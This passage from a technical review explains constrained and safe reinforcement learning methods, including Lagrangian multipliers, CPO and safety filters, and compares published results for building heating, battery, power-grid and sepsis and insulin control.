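The method guarantees little beyond this average. Each update raises λ by at least η(C − d), so after K rounds the average excess cannot be greater than the total rise in λ divided by ηK. If λ grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average cost over training comes down to the limit. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves a version of this result for measured costs, but stresses that it does not bound the number of runs that exceed the limit or show that training converges. It also gives a one-step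 problem in which λ grows forever while the policy stays unsafe, because the network that predicts costs does not identify the unsafe action and raising λ therefore does not steer the policy away from it.

Sometimes no single weight gives the right policy. In the earlier example of two treatments, the aggressive one had an expected cost of 2, the cautious one had 0, and the bound was 1. Suppose the aggressive treatment's reward is 10 points higher. It is then the better choice only when λ is below 5. Training moves λ back and forth around 5, so the policy switches between the treatments. The average cost over training meets the bound, but the policy saved at the end may give every patient the aggressive treatment.

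A neural network also needs many updates to adapt to a new λ, and this delay causes oscillation even when the step size is modest. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, explain the problem in terms of control engineering. Because λ is a running sum of past excesses, it acts as an integral controller, which responds late. λ keeps rising until the policy meets the bound, by which time it may be too high, and it falls only after slack has built up.

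A common remedy, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel introduced in 2020, borrows the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller from industry:

λ = max(0, K_P·e + K_I·(sum of past e) + K_D·(change in e)), where e = C − d

The first term responds to the current excess and the last to its trend, so λ can start to fall before the policy reaches the bound. However, there are now three constants to tune. *LOCU* (2026) tested many combinations on a task with several constraints and found that only a narrow range kept the costs steadily near their bounds. Zhang and colleagues add an estimate of the disturbances that the changing policy causes, and report up to 74 per cent fewer violations on standard benchmarks. These remedies make training smoother, but the limit still applies to an average.

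*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the safety constraint to each state rather than on average. Each state gets its own multiplier, which a second neural network computes. A low glucose reading at night could then be penalized differently from one in the afternoon. The extra network makes the oscillation worse, so the method adds a quadratic penalty to reduce it.

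Learning from fixed records is harder still, because the program cannot try out its policy to measure the cost. Chemingui and colleagues write that Lagrangian methods trained in this way often oscillate or diverge, or produce policies so cautious that they earn almost no reward. Their method chooses λ from a short list of values instead of adjusting it continuously. Even two values worked well on their benchmark.

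### Why a bound of zero pushes the multiplier up

A designer who wants no violations at all may set d to zero. The update then becomes λ ← λ + ηC, and since the cost C is never negative, λ can never fall. The condition that Chemingui and colleagues give for the method also fails, because no policy can have a cost strictly below zero.

This does no harm if the program can avoid every violation. In the heated house with η = 1, λ goes from 0 to 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 and approaches 8, the weight at which the shortfall disappears. But suppose the day sometimes starts with a cold room, so that an average shortfall of 0.5 kelvin-hours is unavoidable. Once λ has passed 8, the policy cannot reduce the shortfall any further, yet λ still rises by 0.5 every round. Programmers usually set a maximum for λ. If the maximum is 100, λ reaches it after another 184 rounds. The finished system then uses the programmer's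 chosen maximum as its weight, just as it would with a fixed penalty.

A small positive bound would let λ settle but would also permit some violations. Chemingui and colleagues describe learning from records under very small bounds as severely under-studied.

### Barriers, limited updates and worst cases

A *barrier function* replaces the multiplier with a term that grows without limit as the cost approaches its bound. Interior-point policy optimisation, an algorithm of this type, maximises:

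J(π) + μ·log(d − C(π))

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as C approaches d, which keeps the policy inside the bound. A smaller μ lets the policy get closer to the bound. In the heated house, where the owner allows a shortfall of 1, μ = 1 gives a shortfall of about 0.84 and μ = 0.1 gives about 0.98. The logarithm is undefined when C is at least d, so training must start from a safe policy, and an error in estimating C can push the policy past the bound. If the bound is zero, the formula does not work for any policy.

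Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, report that earlier researchers used interior-point policy optimisation to relieve overloaded transmission lines by adjusting generators and switching equipment. In their own work on switching, they convert the hard limits on voltage and line flow into graded costs. They argue that a program learns little early in training if it is told only "feasible" or "infeasible". Their costs start from the fraction of nodes outside the voltage range and the fraction of overloaded lines, which do not measure how far a node or line is beyond its limit.

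*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, restricts each update of the policy instead. If Δ is the change in the network's parameters, the algorithm solves:

maximise gᵀΔ

subject to C(πₖ) + bᵀΔ ≤ d and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

Here πₖ is the current policy, g and b are the directions in which reward and cost rise fastest, and H measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the policy's behaviour. The first constraint keeps the predicted cost within the limit, and the second keeps the update small enough for the prediction to be useful. CPO is therefore designed to keep the policy within the limit throughout training, while a multiplier increases only after the policy has exceeded it.

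CPO predicts the cost with a linear approximation based on sampled costs, so the real cost can still exceed the bound. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on this excess, but it is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², which is about 10,000 when γ is 0.99, so the guarantee is very loose for long tasks. CPO also requires more computation than a multiplier and, like a multiplier, controls only the expected cost.

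*Robust training* prepares for errors in the model of the patient or the grid. The designer specifies a set U of plausible models P, and the program looks for the policy that does best in the worst of them:

maximise the minimum over P in U of J(π, P)

subject to the maximum over P in U of C(π, P) ≤ d

The result depends on the choice of U. If U is too wide, it covers patients who do not exist, and the policy becomes too cautious, much as it does under a heavy penalty. If U is too narrow, it may leave out the change that actually happens, and Zhao warns that the worst case over such a set gives false reassurance.

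*Chance-constrained training* requires the total cost to stay within its limit in at least a set share of runs. Rare failures make this hard to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails, a researcher needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, and needs them again for each new policy. Researchers can get that many runs from a simulator but not from a hospital. Su and colleagues find that power-system researchers have made little use of chance constraints and more often use robust training to handle uncertainty. They group penalties, multipliers and barriers together as methods that encourage a policy to keep within its limits but cannot guarantee that it will.

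### A simulated house in Brussels

Researchers who compare a new controller with a conventional one often give one a weighted penalty and the other a constraint, so the results mix the effect of the controller with the effect of how it handles limits. In a November 2026 study, Liebeskind and colleagues separated these effects by testing hard and soft limits with both reinforcement learning and *model predictive control* (MPC), a conventional method that repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the system and carries out the first step of each plan.

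The test case is a simulated 192-square-metre house in Brussels with underfloor heating, a 15-kilowatt heat pump and no cooling. Every 15 minutes, the controller sets the power of the heat pump's compressor. The permitted temperatures form a band around 22.5 °C. In each run, the researchers drew the width of the band at random, between 0.5 and 3 degrees on either side while the family is at home and between 3 and 10 degrees otherwise. The constraint cost is the temperature deviation outside the band, summed over time in kelvin-hours.

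In the soft version, the controller minimises energy use plus w times the violation. Liebeskind and colleagues tried twelve values of w from 0.02 to 2, with MPC and with two learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG. In the hard version, the learning algorithms used a multiplier λ with a maximum of 100 and a constraint bound of zero. MPC used a fixed weight of 1,000, which is high enough for its plan to keep the predicted temperature inside the band whenever possible, just as any weight above 8 removes the shortfall in the earlier example.

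The researchers trained each learning controller five times from different random starting points (seeds), for 1.2 million steps each time, or about 34 years of heating. They tuned the training settings separately for each algorithm and each weight. The table gives averages over three two-week test periods outside the summer. For the learning controllers, the figure after ± is the standard deviation over the five seeds.

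| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard thermostat-type controller | 2.50 | 59.06 |
| Soft MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.47 |
| Soft SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 ± 0.03 | 13.06 ± 5.86 |
| Soft DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 ± 0.03 | 14.29 ± 6.55 |
| Soft SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 ± 0.06 | 3.80 ± 0.29 |
| Soft DDPG, weight 100 | 2.83 ± 0.10 | 5.17 ± 0.39 |
| Hard MPC | 2.30 | 4.34 |
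| Hard SAC (with multiplier) | 2.81 ± 0.03 | 7.49 ± 3.31 |
| Hard DDPG (with multiplier) | 2.76 ± 0.10 | 12.65 ± 6.02 |

All the hard controllers still broke the limits, which was unavoidable because a run can start outside the band and the house has no cooling. The violations were small, though. Even the hard DDPG controller's 12.65 kelvin-hours average only about 0.04 degrees over two weeks.

The multiplier reached its maximum of 100 in all ten runs, as expected from the argument about a zero bound. A fixed weight of 100 led to fewer violations with both algorithms. The search for training settings may explain part of the difference. For the controllers with multipliers, Liebeskind and colleagues looked for the lowest energy use among settings that violated the limits no more than the standard controller, which is a generous allowance. For the controllers with a fixed weight of 100, the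 search penalized every kelvin-hour of violation heavily.

With the smallest penalty weights, the optimal policy was not to heat at all, and the violation reached 2,390 kelvin-hours. The soft MPC started heating at a weight between 0.07 and 0.11, and the learning controllers started at lower weights. Energy use and comfort changed most between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4.

Beyond that range, each further improvement in comfort took much more energy. Between weights of 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding one kelvin-hour took at most 0.003 kilowatt-hours per square metre, or about 0.6 kilowatt-hours for the whole house. Going from a weight of 2 to the hard version took about 13 kilowatt-hours per kelvin-hour avoided with MPC, 25 with SAC and 75 with DDPG. Using that much energy is hard to justify when a room is only slightly too cold.

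Raising the penalty weight from 100 to 1,000 changed the energy use of MPC by only 0.7 per cent, but SAC used 47 per cent more energy at a weight of 100 than at a weight of 2. This is probably because MPC calculates energy use and violations from a model, while SAC has to estimate both from experience. When the penalty is very large, errors in those estimates obscure small differences in energy use, and SAC overheats the house to avoid violations.

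Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight affect energy use more than the choice of algorithm does. This is true of the soft controllers, whose energy use differs by at most 2 per cent at a weight of 2, but it fits the hard controllers less well. The two learning controllers with multipliers used 20 to 22 per cent more energy than the hard MPC and still violated the limits more. The soft MPC with a weight of 2 did better than both learning controllers on energy and comfort.

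The comparison favours MPC in some respects. MPC had perfect forecasts of the weather and of the heat from people and appliances, and the researchers fitted its model to the same simulation that MPC then controlled. The learning controllers received less of the forecast and no past observations, so they could not infer how much heat the floor and walls had stored. Liebeskind and colleagues acknowledge these limitations, and add that they studied only one house in one climate. The learning controllers choose an action in 22 microseconds, while MPC takes about four seconds, but both are fast enough for a decision every 15 minutes.

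### Trading away a forbidden treatment

A trade-off that overheats a house wastes money, but a similar one in medicine can kill a patient. Zhao objected to large negative rewards because optimisation can trade away a clinical exclusion. A penalty greater than any possible gain rules out a forbidden drug as long as the penalty is certain to follow and the program estimates it correctly. But many exclusions concern outcomes that are possible rather than certain. If a treatment earns 100 points and has a 5 per cent chance of an outcome with a penalty of 1,000, the expected penalty is only 50, so the treatment looks worthwhile.

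This objection also applies to multipliers. Suppose the bound allows one forbidden treatment per 100 patients. Among 1,000 patients, the best policy gives the treatment to the ten for whom the program estimates the largest gains, and the multiplier settles between the tenth and eleventh largest estimated gains. The highest estimates are the most likely to be too high, so the forbidden treatment tends to go to patients whose benefit the program has overestimated.

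With a bound of zero, the multiplier rises until violations stop in training or it reaches its maximum, so it again amounts to a large fixed penalty. The multiplier is used only in training, and the finished policy is a network that maps observations to actions without separately checking a new patient's treatment against the rule. If the rule excludes an action, such as giving a drug to which the patient is allergic, it is safer to remove that action from the program's options, as a safety filter does.

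A Lagrange multiplier makes the trade-off easier to discuss because the designer sets a limit on violations instead of a penalty for each one. A doctor can judge whether one low reading per hundred patient-days is acceptable much more easily than whether the penalty for a low reading should be 1.75 points. The limit also keeps its meaning if someone later rescales the reward.

*Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) tests a multiplier on sepsis treatment, using hospital records. The constraint cost is 1 whenever a decision breaks rules based on the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines, for example by giving high doses of vasopressors before enough fluid. The bound allows this in 10 per cent of decisions. Without the constraint, the learned policy broke the rules in 18.2 per cent of decisions. With it, the policy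 still broke them in 7.8 per cent, about the same as the doctors' 7.9 per cent, and its estimated value fell slightly, from 0.591 to 0.582. In a version with a richer description of the patient's condition, the constraint reduced violations from 13.1 to 5.3 per cent of decisions.

The constraint worked as intended and had little downside. In the simpler version, about one decision in 13 still broke the rules, because the bound allows some violations. Doctors break the rules about as often, so some of these decisions may have been right for the patient. The same rate would be unacceptable for a rule that must never be broken.

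An average can also hide which patients' safety limits are violated. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built simulated sepsis patients from hospital records and trained treatment policies with a Lagrangian algorithm. They measured the share of time each patient's lactate, a blood marker that rises in severe sepsis, stayed below 4 millimoles per litre. One policy, trained for the whole population with decisions at fixed intervals, kept lactate below that level 89 per cent of the time on average, but the standard deviation across the 70 test patients was 29 percentage points.

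That spread is close to the largest possible for such an average, which would occur if about 11 per cent of patients were always above the level and the rest never were. The policy therefore seems to have worked almost completely for most patients and failed almost completely for a few. Policies trained separately for each patient did better, at 96 to 97 per cent, but each requires an accurate simulator of that patient.

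### Constraints on patients outside the training data

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested whether a constraint learned on one patient holds for others. They simulated children, adolescents and adults with type 1 diabetes using an insulin pump, and with type 2 diabetes with and without a pump. The program recommends insulin doses and meals, which the patient may or may not accept. Kwon and colleagues trained eight constrained algorithms, including CPO and several that use multipliers, on a single patient from each group, then tested the policies on nine other patients.

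| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, other patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, other patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |

PPO and TRPO are standard learning algorithms. Time in range is the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and a higher risk index means more dangerous readings. Seven of the eight algorithms lost 8 to 13 percentage points of time in range on the new patients. The eighth achieved only 37 per cent even on the training patient. CPO's more careful updates made little difference, since its lead over PPO with a multiplier was smaller than the variation between training runs.

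Differences between patients explain only part of the drop. Training runs lasted one day and tests lasted seven, so errors had more time to build up during testing. Training on a single patient is also an unusually severe test. All eight algorithms had constraints, so the comparison does not measure how much the constraints helped.

The constraint cost adds the predicted risk from high and low glucose to penalties for intervening too often. A bound on this sum allows a policy to offset more dangerous glucose levels by intervening less often, which is the kind of exchange that a separate safety limit should prevent. Bounding the two costs separately would avoid this, but it would add a second multiplier to tune.

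Kwon and colleagues closed the gap without retraining the policies, by adding a safety filter that predicts each new patient's glucose and steers the policy away from risky recommendations. The filter raised time in range by up to 14 percentage points for the algorithms with multipliers.

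## Correcting unsafe actions before they are carried out

The filter that Kwon and colleagues added to their insulin policies works while the system is running. A *safety filter* is any component that checks a proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe. It can correct a policy that was trained without constraints, or even one that acts at random. But the designer has to know in advance what makes an action unsafe, and each type of filter requires different knowledge.

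### Action projection

Action projection replaces an unsafe action with the closest permitted one. If ã is the action the policy proposes in state s, the filter finds the action a that solves:

minimise ‖a − ã‖² subject to h(s, a) ≤ 0

Here h is positive when the predicted result of the action breaks the limit.

Suppose a home battery can store 10 kWh and holds 9.5 kWh. Charging is 90 per cent efficient, so each kilowatt-hour from the supply adds 0.9 kWh. The policy asks for 3 kW for an hour, which would bring the battery to 12.2 kWh. The filter requires:

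9.5 + 0.9a ≤ 10

The largest permitted power is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56 kW, and the filter sends that to the battery instead of 3 kW.

Suppose the sensor reads 0.3 kWh too low. The battery still holds 9.5 kWh, but the filter receives a reading of 9.2 kWh and allows charging at 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89 kW. After an hour the battery holds 10.3 kWh, which exceeds the guaranteed limit of 10 kWh even though the filter calculated correctly and the action passed its check. A designer who knows how far the sensor can err could lower the ceiling to 9.7 kWh, which brings the permitted power back to 0.56 kW. If the sensor is accurate, this margin leaves 3 per cent of the battery's capacity unused.

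When a policy controls several devices, projection has to divide the correction among them. Suppose a house may draw at most 9.2 kW from the grid and its appliances use 1 kW. The policy asks for 7.4 kW for the car and 4 kW for the battery, which would put the house 3.2 kW over the limit. The closest permitted action reduces each by 1.6 kW. But the closest action is not always the best one. If the car has to leave in an hour and the battery can wait, it would be better to take all 3.2 kW from the battery.

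To correct an unsafe action before it is carried out, the designer needs the safety limits, a reliable measurement of the system's present state, and a model of what the action will do. This model is one line of arithmetic for a battery, but a large set of nonlinear equations for the voltages in a grid.

Checking one step ahead may not be enough, because a permitted action can lead to a state with no safe action left. Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022), in *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, address this problem for a small local grid that may suddenly lose its connection to the main network. They use backward reachability analysis, which starts from the states that are acceptable at the end and works back to the states from which the system can still reach them. For example, if a house must survive a three-hour outage while using 1 kWh an hour,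 its battery needs at least 0 kWh at the end, 1 kWh an hour earlier, and 3 kWh when the outage begins, ignoring losses. The filter must therefore stop the policy from discharging the battery below 3 kWh even while the grid is working. The required reserve changes with the time of day because demand does.

### Precomputed shields

Most of the work in shielding happens before training. The designer writes down the safety rules and a simplified model of the system, and a program computes which actions are safe in each state. At run time, the controller only has to look up the safe actions for the current state.

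For the battery, the designer might divide the stored energy into bands of 0.5 kWh and allow charging at 0, 1, 2 or 3 kW for an hour. From the band between 8.5 and 9 kWh, charging at 1 kW brings the battery to at most 9.9 kWh, so the shield permits it. From the band between 9 and 9.5 kWh, the same power could bring it to 10.4 kWh, so the shield permits no charging. A battery at 9.5 kWh therefore receives no charge, although projection would have allowed 0.56 kW.

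Narrower bands waste less capacity but need a longer table. Each added device also multiplies the table's length, so ten batteries with 20 bands each have about ten trillion combinations. Su and colleagues warn that the number of rules rises quickly with system size, and that fixed rules may need to be redesigned when the grid changes.

One paper distinguishes a shield, which removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, from a safety layer, which corrects the action afterwards. But its diagram of a shield shows the shield correcting an action the policy has already chosen. Authors use these labels loosely, so it is better to check what a particular filter does and what model it relies on.

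### Safety layers with a learned model

A *safety layer* in the original sense, from 2018, is a form of action projection for systems without a known model. A neural network learns from data how strongly each action affects the quantity that has a limit. The layer then treats the effect as a straight line:

h(next state) ≈ h(s) + g(s)ᵀa

The vector g(s) contains the learned sensitivities. If at most one limit is in danger at a time, the closest safe action has a simple formula:

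a = ã − max(0, (h(s) + g(s)ᵀã) / (g(s)ᵀg(s))) · g(s)

Suppose the voltage at a solar panel's connection is 1.04 times its nominal value and the limit is 1.05, so h is −0.01. The network estimates that each extra kilowatt raises the voltage by 0.004. If the policy selects an increase of 5 kW, the predicted voltage is 1.06, and the formula reduces the increase to 2.5 kW. But if each kilowatt really raises the voltage by 0.005, the voltage will reach 1.0525, which is over the limit.

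The designer no longer needs the grid's equations but needs data that covers the conditions in which the layer will work. Su and colleagues add that a linear model may fit a strongly nonlinear system poorly, and that several limits can be at risk of violation at once. When several are at risk, the short formula no longer applies, and the layer has to solve a larger problem at every step.

### Lyapunov-based designs

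Control engineers have long used Lyapunov functions to prove that a system returns to its desired operating point after a disturbance. A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number, which is zero at that point and positive elsewhere. If every step lowers V, the system moves towards the operating point and cannot leave the region V ≤ c in which it started.

If a grid's frequency deviates from its nominal value by x hertz, a correction a changes the deviation to x + a. The correction reduces V = x² whenever |x + a| is smaller than |x|. At a deviation of 0.1 Hz, any correction between −0.2 and 0 Hz reduces V. If an unpredictable disturbance can add up to 0.02 Hz in either direction, only corrections between −0.18 and −0.02 Hz are guaranteed to reduce it. Within 0.02 Hz of the nominal frequency, no correction can guarantee a further decrease, so the best available guarantee is that the frequency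 stays close to nominal.

A filter can enforce this condition at every step, or the designer can build it into the structure of the policy network. Su and colleagues take the second approach with a frequency controller that provably returns the grid to its operating point from a large set of states. In a real grid, V combines many variables, and one of them can move further from its target while V falls. Stability therefore guarantees that the frequency stays within its limits only if every state with V ≤ c meets those limits.

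The designer must know the dynamics and find a suitable V, and there is no general way to find one. Su and colleagues say this is why power-system researchers have made limited use of the method.

### Fallback controllers

The simplest filter checks whether the proposed action is safe and, if it isn't, hands control to a simpler backup controller already known to be safe. The filter doesn't have to search for the closest safe action. If a battery is full, for example, the backup controller can stop charging it.

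*Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) tested this idea on a simulated energy system with a gas boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power plant, a heat store and a battery. The system can buy any amount of electricity from the grid but has no outside source of heat, so its heat production has to match demand. The policy sets the output of all five devices every 15 minutes.

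In SafeFallback, a program checks whether a proposed action would keep the heat balance. If it would not, a priority rule replaces the action, running the combined plant first and using the boiler for the rest of the heat. The learning algorithm then records both the safe action with its actual reward and the rejected action with the same reward minus a penalty, so that the policy learns to stop proposing the rejected action.

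In the GiveSafe method, when an action fails the safety check, the algorithm records a penalty and the policy chooses again until an action passes. The published procedure has no fallback and does not limit the number of attempts, so a real plant would need a rule for what to do if the policy finds no safe action in time.

Ceusters and colleagues compared both methods with the same learning algorithm without a filter, and with OptLayer, an earlier method that uses projection. The table gives averages over five runs, each with 15 simulated years of training. At the start, the policies act at random. Utility compares the combined loss from energy cost and discomfort with that of the trained, unfiltered policy, so a utility of 35.5 per cent means the loss is about 2.8 times as large. Heat mismatch is the difference between heat production and demand, as a share of total demand.

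| Method | Utility at start | Utility after training | Heat mismatch at start | Heat mismatch after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 35.5% | 100% | 146.0% | 21.0% |
| OptLayer | 77.8% | 104.0% | 15.6% | 10.4% |
| SafeFallback | 94.6% | 102.9% | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| GiveSafe | 82.8% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |

SafeFallback starts well because most random actions fail the check, so most of the actions carried out come from the priority rule. The unfiltered policy needed almost two and a half simulated years to reach that starting level. Training added only about eight percentage points to SafeFallback's utility, while the heat mismatch rose from 7.0 to 10.1 per cent. Some of the gain probably came from matching demand less closely to save money. OptLayer had the best policy at the end, although the paper's abstract mentions only its lower starting point.

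Ceusters and colleagues describe their constraints as hard but allow a mismatch of up to 15 per cent. They acknowledge that this limit is relatively high and say they chose it to keep the computation manageable. A building that receives 15 per cent less heat than it needs would meet the constraint. The mismatch figures are averages relative to total demand, so they don't show how large the mismatch was in the worst quarter-hour.

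The check depends on learned functions that predict each device's output, with average errors of 0.3 to 1.4 per cent of the device's range. OptLayer used cruder linear equations and slightly exceeded the 15 per cent limit at the start. SafeFallback's initial mismatch rose from 7.0 to 7.6 per cent when Ceusters and colleagues gave it simpler equations for the heat pump and the heat store. They suggest a stricter tolerance to compensate, which is the same kind of margin as the lower ceiling for the battery.

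### A filter on real equipment

In *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) tested projection combined with fallback on physical copies of the electrical systems of four houses. Each had a battery, solar panels and equipment that imitated household appliances and a car charger. Every five seconds, the filter moved the proposed charging powers to the closest permitted values. If the proposal was too far from the permitted values, a simple rule took over.

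Over 48 days, the houses under the reinforcement learning controller still exceeded the grid limit by 593.9 watt-hours, equivalent to about 3 kW over the limit for 12 minutes. A decision-tree controller with the same filter and household consumption exceeded it by only 27.1 watt-hours. The learning controller was still training and probably operated near the limit more often, where any error in the filter matters. Electricity also cost 25.5 per cent more under the learning controller than under the other methods.

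Ruddick and colleagues conclude that the filter allows safe training in the real world if the constraint function is accurate, but they also call it "error-prone". They still found it useful with every controller they tested, including the conventional ones.

### A 2026 filter for building heating

Some filters need no model of the building. Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026) used one in a simulation of a bedroom in a Swiss research building, described in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*. The grid operator can ask the building to use less energy than usual for up to ten hours, for example 30 per cent less between 6 pm and 4 am. The learned policy adjusts the heating valve every 15 minutes, and the filter ensures that total energy use stays within the agreed amount.

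The filter divides the remaining energy by the remaining time and allows some deviation above the result:

largest permitted action = (remaining energy / remaining time) × (1 + τ)

With N steps left, the policy can use at most a fraction (1 + τ)/N of the remaining energy in the next step, where τ is a tolerance. For example, if 3 kWh remain for five hours, the average is 0.6 kW, and a τ of 0.5 permits up to 0.9 kW. The tolerance is larger when the room is cold or electricity is cheap, and it shrinks towards the end of the period. The total cannot exceed the agreed amount as long as (1 + τ)/N never exceeds one, so τ must be zero in the last step.

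This guarantee is fairly easy to obtain because the limit applies to the energy that the controller itself uses. The filter only needs data on how much energy is used at each valve position. The guarantee does not cover room temperature, which depends on the weather, the sun and the neighbouring rooms.

In the simulations, the learned policy missed some requests on its own but met all of them with the filter. Over a month, the filter increased comfort violations from 100.56 to 103.56 kelvin-hours and costs from 18.07 to 19.42 Swiss francs. With a conventional thermostat-type controller, which did not respond to the requests, violations were 97.12 kelvin-hours and costs were 40.75 francs. The paper's abstract reports lower energy use and cost for the filtered controller than for the learned controller alone, but over the month the filtered controller used 8 per cent more energy.

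### What a claim of 100 per cent safety requires

Su and colleagues cite a projection-based voltage controller with a "guaranteed 100% safety rate". Such a result is possible in a simulation, but it may be weak evidence of safety on a real grid. If the filter and the simulator use the same equations, the filter predicts every outcome exactly. The battery filter above would also score 100 per cent in a simulator with perfect sensors and a charging efficiency of exactly 90 per cent, which would show that the programmers had implemented it correctly.

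On real equipment, the guarantee also requires the measurements and the model to be accurate, or their errors to stay within a known margin. A safe action has to exist in every state the system can reach, the filter has to act quickly enough, and the equipment has to do what the filter commands. Su and colleagues list sensor delays, lost messages, worn equipment and changes in the grid's layout as reasons why a method that satisfies its constraints in theory may break them in use. Emergency control may require a response within 100 to 300 milliseconds, and solving the projection alone can take too long. Su and colleagues recommend independent safety checks, fallback mechanisms or conservative margins in addition to the filter.

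The limits can also be incomplete. Huo, Liu and colleagues, in *Optimal Management of Grid-Interactive Efficient Buildings via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), report strict guarantees for buildings with heating, solar panels and storage. These guarantees rest on hard steady-state rules, which describe a system after it has settled and do not by themselves cover what happens while it is changing.

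In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) certified a finished policy instead of filtering its actions. They simulated eight heated and cooled zones in Morocco and recorded how the temperatures changed under the policy. Their proof assumes that every possible state lies close to a recorded one. It uses estimated Lipschitz constants, which measure how sensitive the building and the policy are to small differences, to calculate that the next temperature could differ from the recorded one by at most 0.997 °C. If every recorded temperature is at least that far inside the comfort range of 20 to 26 °C, the zones can never leave it.

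The proof is valid if its assumptions hold, but the data cannot show that they do. Ziadi and colleagues estimated the building's sensitivity from the largest changes they observed, and the true maximum may be larger. They used the distances between recorded states to measure how well the data covers the possible states, but these distances give no information about a heatwave outside the simulated weather year. They acknowledge that the certificate depends on the quality of the estimates and the conditions the data covers.

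The certificate also applies to a different policy from the one in the main results. The original policy reduced comfort violations by 67 per cent, but at least one zone was still outside the comfort range in 15.4 per cent of time steps. For the certificate, Ziadi and colleagues retrained the policy with 99 per cent of the weight on comfort. A reader of the abstract could easily assume that the certified policy also achieved the 67 per cent reduction.

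### Projecting a policy instead of an action

Su and colleagues use "projection" for two operations. Action projection corrects each action while the system is running, and projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO) corrects the policy during training. Each PCPO update first changes the policy to increase the reward, then moves it to the closest policy π that keeps the expected cost within its limit, C(π) ≤ d. Bui and colleagues give problems with instantaneous constraints a separate name, state-wise constrained Markov decision processes.

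A policy that overfills a battery by 0.5 kWh on one day in ten has an expected excess of 0.05 kWh a day. If the bound d is 0.05, the policy already satisfies the limit, so projecting it changes nothing. An accurate action filter would still correct the action on each day the battery would be overfilled.

A policy trained with PCPO or the related CPO algorithm, like one trained with a multiplier, runs without any check on its actions once training ends. Su and colleagues nevertheless describe projection in general as able to satisfy hard constraints at every step. They are more careful in their tables, where they label the constraints as soft in both studies that used CPO alone and as hard in the one study that combined CPO with a rule that removes invalid actions.

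### Filters for drug doses

The simplest medical filter is a dose cap, which reduces any larger dose to the permitted maximum. The designer only has to choose that maximum, but the choice may be difficult because a cap that suits most adults can be too high for a child or an unusually sensitive patient. Several permitted doses in a row can also add up to a dangerous amount, so a cap on each dose is usually combined with a cap on the total over several hours.

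A more detailed filter compares the dose with the patient's current condition. Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, combined such a filter with constrained training, using four constraints derived from the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines. The program first uses a Lagrangian method to learn a policy from recorded treatment. A filter then checks each recommendation against the guidelines before it is carried out. They tested the result on ICU-Sepsis, a simulated benchmark built from hospital records.

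The policy from the first stage broke the constraints in 22.88 per cent of decisions, which was still the lowest rate among the methods compared. The filter reduced this to 0.41 per cent by changing about 21 per cent of the policy's decisions.

This is strong evidence that a filter enforces written rules much better than constrained training alone, but weaker evidence that patients would be safer, since a decision can follow the guidelines and still be wrong for a particular patient. The filter also changes one decision in five, which makes it a large part of the treatment strategy. The 78.4 per cent survival rate that Zhang and Mi report for the learned policy therefore can't be assumed to apply to the filtered one.

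The filter looks up whether a treatment is allowed. It is much harder to predict whether the treatment will keep blood pressure or glucose within safe limits, because drugs act slowly and affect patients differently.

Ignoring meals and other influences, suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, spread evenly over four hours. The patient's glucose is 250 mg/dL, the safe minimum is 70, and the policy proposes 4 units. A filter that predicts only one hour ahead calculates a fall to 200 and allows the dose, but glucose reaches 50 after four hours. A filter that counts the full effect would allow only 3.6 units. It would also have to subtract the remaining effect of earlier doses, which it can only estimate.

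The patient's sensitivity to insulin is also uncertain. If one unit might lower glucose by anything from 30 to 80 mg/dL, the filter has to use the 80 figure and can allow only 2.25 units. For a patient whose true value is 30, this dose lowers glucose only to about 182 mg/dL, still above the healthy range. The kind of safety margin that took up 3 per cent of the battery's capacity can therefore leave a patient undertreated. Glucose control is one of the easier medical cases because frequent measurements help to narrow the range, whereas many drugs have no equivalent of a continuous glucose sensor.

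A safe fallback is also harder to find in medicine. A battery can stop charging, but stopping vasopressors can kill a patient with sepsis, and keeping the previous dose can be just as dangerous if the patient's condition has changed. The usual fallback is a clinician, who can reject the recommendation and choose another treatment.

Clinician override is itself a safety filter, and it can use information that the program doesn't have, such as how the patient looks or what the family has said. But it works only if clinicians have time to check the recommendations and don't start accepting them unchecked. That is realistic for a sepsis treatment that changes every few hours, but not for an insulin pump that makes a decision every ten minutes, so the pump also needs automatic limits.

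### Which methods power-system researchers use

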